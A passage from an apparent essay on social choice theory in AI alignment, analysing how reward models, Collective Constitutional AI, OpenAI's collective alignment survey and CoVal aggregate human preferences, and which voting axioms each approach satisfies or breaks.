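Borda scores are neutral between acts, because swapping two responses' names swaps their scores, but they also depend on which other responses are on the list. Suppose the language model in the joke example also writes three rewordings of B, and annotators are evenly split between any two of the four versions. Each version of B now averages (40% + 100% + 3 × 50%)/5 = 58%, while A still has 60%. A overtakes B although nobody has changed their mind about either, so the rule violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives.

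The earlier axiom of replication invariance does not rule this out, because it applies only when every act is copied, and copying every response once would leave the order of the Borda scores unchanged. Language models instead tend to produce many versions of a few answers, so the rewards can depend on how often the model rephrased each one.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove that standard training is not robust to such near-copies, and propose a weighted loss that is. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies nearer to it than to any other response on the list. The loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses. If A, B and C each start with a third of the space, the four versions of B split B's third, and B wins again. In a case study with responses written by the language model GPT-4o mini,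 adding near-copies significantly changed the standard rewards for responses about art and romance, but hardly changed the weighted ones.

Someone has to choose the measure of distance between responses that the weights require. A polite refusal and a rude one may count as near-copies under one measure and as very different under another. The repair therefore uses something like partial neutrality, and it works best if people accept the chosen measure of similarity.

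Linear rewards are not even neutral in the basic sense, which requires that if two responses swap places in everyone's ranking, they also swap places in the result. The medium response in the earlier example can never come first, so it cannot take the long response's place when the long one wins, because each response keeps its own features. Full neutrality would be too much to demand, since a reward model has to use resemblances between responses to score new ones. The objection is that the features usually come from earlier training on text, so the annotators have no say in which resemblances count.

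### When a response loses by winning

Miller's responsiveness axiom cannot be applied directly to comparison data, because annotators can become more tolerant of every response without changing any of their comparisons. The closest equivalent is monotonicity. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines it for a system's behaviour as the requirement that if some people move a response up in their rankings and change nothing else, the system must not become less likely to give that response.

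Borda satisfies the corresponding condition for rankings, since moving a response up raises its own score and cannot raise any other response's. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for unrestricted rewards, which is that an extra comparison in favour of y never reduces y's lead over any other response. The probability of y depends only on these leads and on the system's original behaviour, so it does not fall either.

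The guarantee is weaker for models whose rewards share parameters. Under mild conditions near a well-defined minimum of the loss, if y wins an extra comparison against z and that comparison has a small weight, y's reward does not fall relative to z's. For linear rewards with a suitable penalty on large parameters, this holds for any number of extra comparisons. But y's reward can still fall in absolute terms or relative to a third response's.

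A linear reward can violate monotonicity of behaviour, as the three responses with lengths 0, 1 and 2 show. Suppose the weight on length starts at 0, so the system gives each response a third of the time. Annotators then choose the medium response over the long one, and training lowers the weight to −1, which makes the rewards 0, −1 and −2. The medium response is now more likely than the long one, as it should be, but its probability has fallen from 33% to 24% because the short response gained from a comparison that didn't include it.

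Bareilles and colleagues saw similar effects in practice. They trained six of Meta's Llama language models with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Some training steps lowered the score of the preferred response, and others raised the score of the rejected one. An annotator who knew this might have reason to misreport a preference.

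Under Ge and colleagues' rule, a response ranked first stays first if an annotator moves it up, which is a partial guarantee. Neither result covers everything a developer might want from a large reward model. In such a model, raising one response changes many comparisons at once, and the shared parameters affect responses that nobody compared.

### Lotteries and separate preferences

When majority preferences form a cycle, any ranking has to overrule a majority. A maximal lottery instead chooses a response at random, with probabilities set so that no other response or lottery would beat it on average in a majority comparison. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer x to y, 65% prefer y to z, and 70% prefer z to x. The maximal lottery gives x with probability 3/9, y with 4/9 and z with 2/9. Against x, for instance, y loses by 20 points and z wins by 40, so the lottery's average margin is 4/9 × (−20)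 + 2/9 × 40 = 0. If one response beats all the others, the lottery always chooses it, so in the joke example it chooses A. Nash learning from human feedback is a training method that aims at such lotteries by having the system compete against versions of itself.

The main argument for these lotteries concerns welfare. Suppose each annotator's benefit from a response lies between 0 and 1, and a number η measures how reliably annotators choose the response that benefits them more. A rule's distortion is the highest possible average benefit divided by the average benefit the rule delivers, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang that for large η, the distortion of a maximal lottery is at most about η/2. No rule given one anonymous comparison per annotator can guarantee less. Always choosing the Borda winner has a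 distortion of at least about η. These bounds describe worst cases, so they do not show that lotteries do better on ordinary prompts. Adding exact copies of a response does not affect the lottery, but adding near-copies can.

Another approach keeps each person's preferences separate until the developer decides how to combine them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of features. It summarises a system by its impact, the average effect of its choices on those features compared with tossing a coin between the two options each time. Each person's welfare is then a weighted sum of the components of the impact, and finding the system with the highest total welfare becomes a standard optimisation problem, even with a limit on how much anyone may lose.

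For instance, suppose a system decides where two deliveries of donated food go. For the first delivery, Ann's choice is worth 3 more to her than Ben's choice, and 1 less to him. For the second, her choice is worth 2 more to her and 1 less to him. Following Ann both times gives the highest total. Compared with tossing a coin, she gains an average of 1.25 per delivery and Ben loses 0.5. If nobody may do worse than under the coin toss, the best system follows Ann on the first delivery and Ben on the second. She then gains an average of 0.25 and he loses nothing, but the total gain per delivery falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

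Maximising total welfare gives people a reason to exaggerate their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that two other methods give nobody a reason to lie, and do what everyone wants if all preferences are identical. One takes a separate vote on each choice, and the other follows the preferences of one person chosen at random. They illustrate the methods' consequences with real people's preferences about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, responses from language models, and trolley problems, in which someone must decide whom to save from an accident. A decision about kidneys or food can harm someone much more than an unwelcome answer from a language model can, so limiting how much any one person can lose seems more important in those cases than whether the system follows Borda or the majority.

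### No line between permitted and forbidden

A comparison records which of two responses an annotator prefers, but not whether the annotator finds either one acceptable. The five annotators in the joke example could give the same rankings whether they thought all three responses were fine or all three were disgraceful, and those rankings would produce the same reward model.

The mathematics has the same gap. As Hollender and Kraiczy note, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the loss unchanged. The constant also cancels out of the system's probabilities, so a reward of zero does not mark the limit of what people accept. Comparisons can give a community's ranking of responses but not its standard in Miller's sense. Training on comparisons makes the better responses more likely, even when the best one available is unacceptable.

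Declining to answer might serve as a reference point. Two of the five annotators would rather the system decline than write the cruel joke (A), so perhaps they would forbid A. Majority rule and unanimity-to-forbid would then permit A, while a quota of two would forbid it. But this inference is unreliable, because someone may find a joke acceptable and still think declining is better.

It is safer to ask annotators directly whether each response is acceptable. Their answers form a profile of standards, so the four axioms apply, and so does Miller's theorem if the community may never forbid everything. If everyone accepts declining, then declining plays the same role as waiting for a gap in the traffic did for drivers, and majority rule satisfies all four axioms. It seems plausible that everyone would accept declining a request for a cruel joke, but much less plausible when a user describes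 heart attack symptoms, because many people would consider declining unacceptable.

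## Writing an AI system's rules from public judgements

Some developers have asked people directly which rules an AI system should follow. An earlier project by Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) combined people's choices instead of rules. It used data from the Moral Machine, a website on which 1.3 million people said whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The system learned a model of each person's preferences, averaged the models, and applied a voting rule to new dilemmas. It always picked one of the available options, even if people would have found all of them unacceptable. Later projects used language models and written rules.

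### Collective Constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI system uses them to compare responses during training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this leaves the aggregation problem in place, because someone still has to combine people's views about the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt by the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project to combine the views of members of the public on such principles.

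1. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography. They excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because pilots without this filter attracted spam.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI system should behave, and could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
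3. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also removed demands that the model could not meet, such as that it should report illegal activity.
4. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. Each statement's score, called group-aware consensus, was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second.
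5. The researchers took the statements with the highest scores until they had 95 different ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score that got in was 0.723.
6. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction for comparing responses. The result was a constitution of 75 principles.

If both groups supported a statement equally, it needed about 85% support in each, because 0.85² ≈ 0.723. A statement with 80% support in both would have scored 0.64 and failed, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". The larger group also could not get a statement in by itself. If everyone in that group and 70% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it scored only 0.70, despite about 89% support overall. The 89% is approximate because the group sizes Huang and colleagues give, 708 and 386, add up to more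 than 1,002. A statement with 86% support in both groups scored 0.74 and got in.

This formula protects only minorities that the software detects. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants belong to a religious minority and are spread evenly over the two groups. A rule that all of them reject and everyone else accepts scores 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90.

The formula satisfies anonymity in the sense that the result stays the same if people exchange their complete voting records, because the groups depend only on the votes. However, one vote changes the smaller group's share nearly twice as much as the larger group's. The formula is also neutral between statements, but the moderators removed statements for their content.

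Fixing the number of ideas at 95 violates responsiveness. Suppose many participants stop minding if an AI system is scary, and the rule against scariness drops out of the top 95. The next-ranked prohibition takes its place, although nobody has become stricter about anything. Unanimity fails for the same reason. If everyone accepted the same 60 ideas and rejected all the others, the procedure would add 35 ideas that everyone rejected. The researchers would surely have stopped before adding those, but that would have meant using a different procedure.

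A fixed cut-off would remove this fault but not a second one, which comes from how the software groups people. Suppose all ten members of group A and eight of the ten in group B accept a rule, giving it a score of 0.8. Three of those eight then come to accept other rules that are popular in group A, and the software moves them there. Only five of the seven people left in group B accept the original rule, so the rule's score falls to 0.71 and it drops out, although nobody has stopped supporting it.

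Chance also influenced the result. The 275 statements received at most 139 votes each on average. If 90 of those 139 votes came from the larger group and 49 from the smaller, the score of a statement with 85% support in both groups has a standard error of about 0.05. The median statement scored 0.70, so another sample could easily have changed which statements near the cut-off were included.

### From agreed rules to actual answers

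Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's own. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test for social stereotypes. On a survey-based test of political opinions, its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the other model's. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public's model refusing more often to give an opinion. The public may have wanted those refusals, since people can hold strong political views and still want an AI system to keep out of politics.

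The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) has since used the public's 75 principles to evaluate other models by having an AI judge rank their answers under each principle. Like the comparisons used to train reward models, these rankings do not show whether even the best answer is acceptable.

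The rewording in the last step has a similar effect. Some of the statements that participants voted on took the form "The AI should not do X", which separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. The constitution replaced them with instructions such as "Choose the response that is least scary", which only rank responses. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model declined and Anthropic's version wrote one. The participants had not voted on whether an AI system may tell a horror story, and many who disliked the idea of a scary AI might have allowed it.

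Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and take this as a sign of common ground, though it is easy to agree that an AI system should be kind, honest and helpful. They acknowledge that people may accept a principle and disagree about how to apply it. The constitution has no rule for cases where its principles conflict, which leaves the trade-off to the model. Participants voted on one statement that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither got enough support in both groups, so the constitution does not settle which should take priority.

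### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project that worked from people's judgements of particular answers towards general rules. The company already had rules in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It recruited about 1,000 people across 19 countries, all able to read English and a third living in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four responses to each, and explained the ranking.

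An AI model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is an average, so it could mean that everyone accepts most of the Model Spec, or that most people accept all of it and a minority rejects it. OpenAI warns that the ranking model had been trained on data about human preferences, which may have raised the agreement.

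An AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed amendments, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. A researcher also read the responses and drafted amendments by hand, noticing that participants cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent in one conversation, which the automated method had missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views.

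The aggregation rule was therefore to consider changes that increased agreement with participants, subject to the company's veto. The veto breaks the unanimity axiom, because the reviewers could reject a change that every participant wanted. The project also openly broke neutrality, since OpenAI was less willing to change the rules at the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy. The reason for both was that a participant who judges one political message at a time cannot see that the same permission might allow mass manipulation. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a veto rests on evidence of such risks or on the company's commercial interests.

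It is impossible to tell whether the process satisfied anonymity or responsiveness. *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) classifies anonymity as typically a property of a rule, not of a single result. OpenAI published the participants' data, but nobody can rerun the internal review with two people's opinions swapped.

A later project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), turned the same survey into explicit criteria for good answers. Participants rated each criterion from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could write their own. After cleaning, the data contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, many of which contradicted one another. For example, on a prompt from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued, participants' average ratings favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgemental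 tone.

CoVal therefore comes in two versions. The full version keeps all the criteria and weights each by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant wrote a criterion, only that participant rated it. A criterion that its author rates 8 has the same weight as one that 16 people rate 4 on average, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. The short version keeps up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. For the hiring prompt, it includes a warning about legal penalties and a challenge to sexist stereotypes, but leaves out the moral objection and the neutral tone.

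To test the criteria, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. Given two responses, the criteria predicted which one an individual would choose a little over 60% of the time, but predicted which one ranked higher in the group's average ranking about 75% of the time.

### Larger exercises in 2026

The largest recent survey, Anthropic's *Public Record*, asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI but did not ask them to write rules. In the first results (Anthropic, 2026), job loss was the most common fear in every state, and 64% of respondents shared it. A developer can learn from such a survey what worries people, but a common fear of job loss does not settle whether a system should help an employer plan redundancies.

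*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) uses AI to draft the rules themselves. In one exercise, on how to govern swarms of AI agents, an AI drafter proposes a policy, representatives comment, and the drafter revises it to better reflect their opinions. This continues for 5 to 20 rounds, and the drafter decides when further discussion would no longer change the policy. The aggregation rule is therefore the drafter's own judgement, guided by written instructions that don't guarantee any of the four axioms. Unlike a committee, though, a program can be rerun, so researchers could exchange two representatives' opinions and check whether the policy changes more than it does between identical runs.

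None of these projects has replaced the developers' own decisions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that major companies have explored ways to democratise AI alignment, but that these attempts do not seem to have been "meaningfully adopted". Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents the document that now shapes its Claude models as a description of the company's own vision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the ways the company is investing in public feedback.

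### Which axiom gave way

An AI system has to permit something to be useful and forbid something to be safe, and there are far more possible responses than people. Under those conditions, as an earlier proof showed, no rule can satisfy all four axioms for every conceivable profile. The three rules that the projects stated clearly enough to test fail in different places:

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey | CoVal, short version |
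|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Highest group-aware scores, up to 95 ideas | Changes that raise agreement, subject to a veto | Up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings |
| Unanimity | No, because it always fills the list | No, because of the veto | No, because a fifth criterion drops out even if everyone wants it |
| Anonymity | Yes, for complete voting records | Impossible to check | Yes, if people also exchange the criteria they wrote |
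| Neutrality between acts | Yes for the formula, no for the moderation | No, because top-level rules are harder to change | Yes for the ratings, no for the cleaning |
| Responsiveness | No | Impossible to check | No, because another criterion can fill a vacant place |

Collective Constitutional AI and CoVal both gave up responsiveness by filling a fixed number of places on a list, so the list is never empty, however much people disagree. OpenAI instead gave up unanimity and neutrality. Its Model Spec already permits some things and forbids others, and it stays in force wherever the reviewers reject a change.

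A developer could also keep the axioms and accept a rule that would fail in a hypothetical community. For example, Anthropic could have adopted every statement with at least 80% support. A fixed quota like this satisfies all four axioms, but it produces an empty constitution if people agree on too little. The actual participants agreed on enough to avoid this. If the voters on each statement were divided between the groups in the same proportions as all participants, every statement in the actual constitution had at least 82% support, so the quota would have adopted them all. Requiring complete agreement would have been much riskier, because the highest score was 0.96, where 1 means that everyone agrees.

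However, the 80% quota would adopt a rule that everyone in the larger group supported even if only 44% of the smaller group did. The group-aware score for that rule would be 0.44. A developer has a reason to give up responsiveness if they want to protect the smaller group, but not if they only want a list of a certain length.

### The case for social choice

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should use voting theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. They expect this to make AI systems fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted. They also give an example that shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose 23 people rank three options:

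| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

- The Borda rule gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
- The ranked pairs rule starts from majority comparisons. Here they form a cycle, because A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The rule drops the narrowest majority, and B wins.

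Although the theory supports three different winners, it can still help a developer see which desirable properties each rule lacks. It doesn't establish which of those properties matters most. A developer who ignores the theory still ends up with a rule, but without having considered its faults. This happens with Borda when developers train reward models on comparisons.

### Choices that come before the vote

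*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) argues that designers must decide who counts as a member of society (standing), how to find out what each person values (measurement), and how to combine the results (aggregation). They cannot leave these decisions to society's values, because society has no aggregate values until someone has made them.

The public-input projects illustrate this. Anthropic and its partners decided to ask US adults who had heard of generative AI, to use short statements, and to stop at 95 ideas. OpenAI required its participants to read English and chose the prompts. Participants voted on none of these decisions. All of them are defensible, but so are many alternatives, and Baum worries that designers may search the defensible options for one that produces the result they want.

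People can also manipulate a system after its design is complete, by changing who belongs to the population or what its members think. In Baum's most extreme example, a country builds a powerful AI system that follows the values of everyone alive, and a rival kills that country's population so that the system will follow the rival's values. Anonymity does not prevent this, because an anonymous rule counts whoever is left. If AI systems ever gained standing, someone could copy one a million times, and an anonymous rule would count a million votes.

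Education and honest argument also change people's values, so not all influence is bad. Baum concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard to tell good influence from bad, and that this standard cannot come from the aggregate values it is meant to protect. Designers could also give up social choice and use another ethical framework.

A defender of aggregation can answer that the other frameworks have the same problem. A company that writes a constitution by itself also decides whose values count, and gives standing to very few people. Designers can limit their influence by publishing their choices before anyone votes and then checking how much the result depends on those choices. Huang and colleagues released their data and code, so anyone can recalculate the scores with three groups instead of two, or without groups. If a principle is included under every reasonable method, it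 does not matter much why the designers preferred theirs. This check works for aggregation, but it can't be used to find out how people would have voted on questions nobody asked, or what the excluded people would have said.

### Negotiated norms instead of combined preferences

The best-known theoretical argument for aggregation comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose an AI system and all the people it serves satisfy the standard axioms for rational choice under uncertainty and have the same beliefs. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the system must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities:

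U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone with an equal chance of being any member of society would choose equal weights.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject this as a basis for AI objectives. They doubt that a single number can represent everything a person values, and argue that comparing such numbers between people requires a moral justification that utility theory does not supply. They also point out that the answers developers collect may not measure what matters. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted stories, but still think, all things considered, that it should not do so. If most annotators don't notice a certain kind of insult, pooling their judgements will teach the system to produce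 it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead aligning each AI system with norms for its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should respect its user's choices without helping to harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think companies and governments with different interests are more likely to accept a limited set of norms than an AI system that optimises everyone's preferences at once, and that such a system would concentrate enormous power.

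Zhi-Xuan and colleagues disagree with Conitzer and colleagues less than it first appears. They count Collective Constitutional AI as a step towards their own approach, because it collects principles for good assistance instead of personal preferences. A group that cannot agree on a norm may have to vote on it, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect a theory of negotiated norms to draw on social choice.

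The main difficulty is disagreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that nobody could reasonably reject. If every objection counted as reasonable, each person would have a veto, and few prohibitions would survive. Otherwise, someone has to decide which objections are reasonable, just as Devlin's court had to decide what a reasonable defendant would believe.

They have three answers. First, developers can use norms that people would agree to if they negotiated, without holding an actual negotiation. Second, people who disagree can each use a system with their own norms if it hardly affects outsiders. Third, agreeing on a few norms should be easier than agreeing on how to rank all possible outcomes. The first answer is the weakest, because a developer who predicts an imaginary agreement can easily predict the one it prefers. The second and third are more convincing, but they apply least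 to the most dangerous systems, which affect everyone.

Negotiation has one advantage that Miller's theorem does not account for. The theorem assumes that people's standards and the list of acts are fixed, but people who negotiate can change both. Suppose parents want an AI system to refuse all questions about drugs, and health workers want it to answer them frankly. A vote between the two policies would leave one side with nothing. If the two groups talked, they might find that both accept a third policy, under which the system explains the dangers of an overdose but does not say where to buy drugs.

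The public would need representatives in such talks. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of randomly selected citizens. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that a comprehensive constitution written by a company leaves less room for democratic disagreement, which is a reason to set up such a council before the companies' rules become settled. But setting one up would still require Baum's three decisions, because a council needs members, an agenda and a way to decide when its members disagree.

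### Several standards instead of one

Pluralists question whether there should be a single standard. OpenAI accepts that no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everybody, and lets users personalise its models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour many AI systems with different norms.

For some disagreements, letting each user choose is clearly better than a vote. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users want an AI system never to swear, and the other 400 want one that swears as freely as they do. Any single standard disappoints at least 400 people, while a setting that each user can change disappoints nobody. CoVal's criteria also support individual settings, since they matched the group's average much better than they predicted individual choices.

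The setting works like the liberal rule, under which each person decides about themselves, so someone must again determine which acts concern only one person. A user's choice about swearing affects hardly anyone else, but a request for help tracking a former partner's movements mainly concerns the partner.

Conitzer and colleagues mention another form of pluralism, in which a voting rule selects several answers that together represent the voters, and the system presents all of them. This would suit a question such as whether a universal basic income would help the economy, but not an AI agent's decision about whether to send an email.

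User choice therefore needs limits, and those limits are a single standard for everyone. Pluralists can reply that this standard is much smaller than a complete one, so it overrules fewer people. Unanimity-to-forbid is also more attractive as a limit than as a complete standard, because people who dislike something it permits can switch that off for themselves. But if even one person saw nothing wrong with poisoning a reservoir, the AI's help with doing so would stay available to everyone. So the limits need a lower quota for forbidding acts that endanger other people, which departs from full neutrality.

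Many people also never change their settings. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's defaults are powerful, and suggests that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different perspective. Someone would then have to decide how many to offer. If the developer sorted people by their votes, as Anthropic's researchers did, and offered one default for each of two groups, the 50 members of the religious minority would still have no default that reflected their views.
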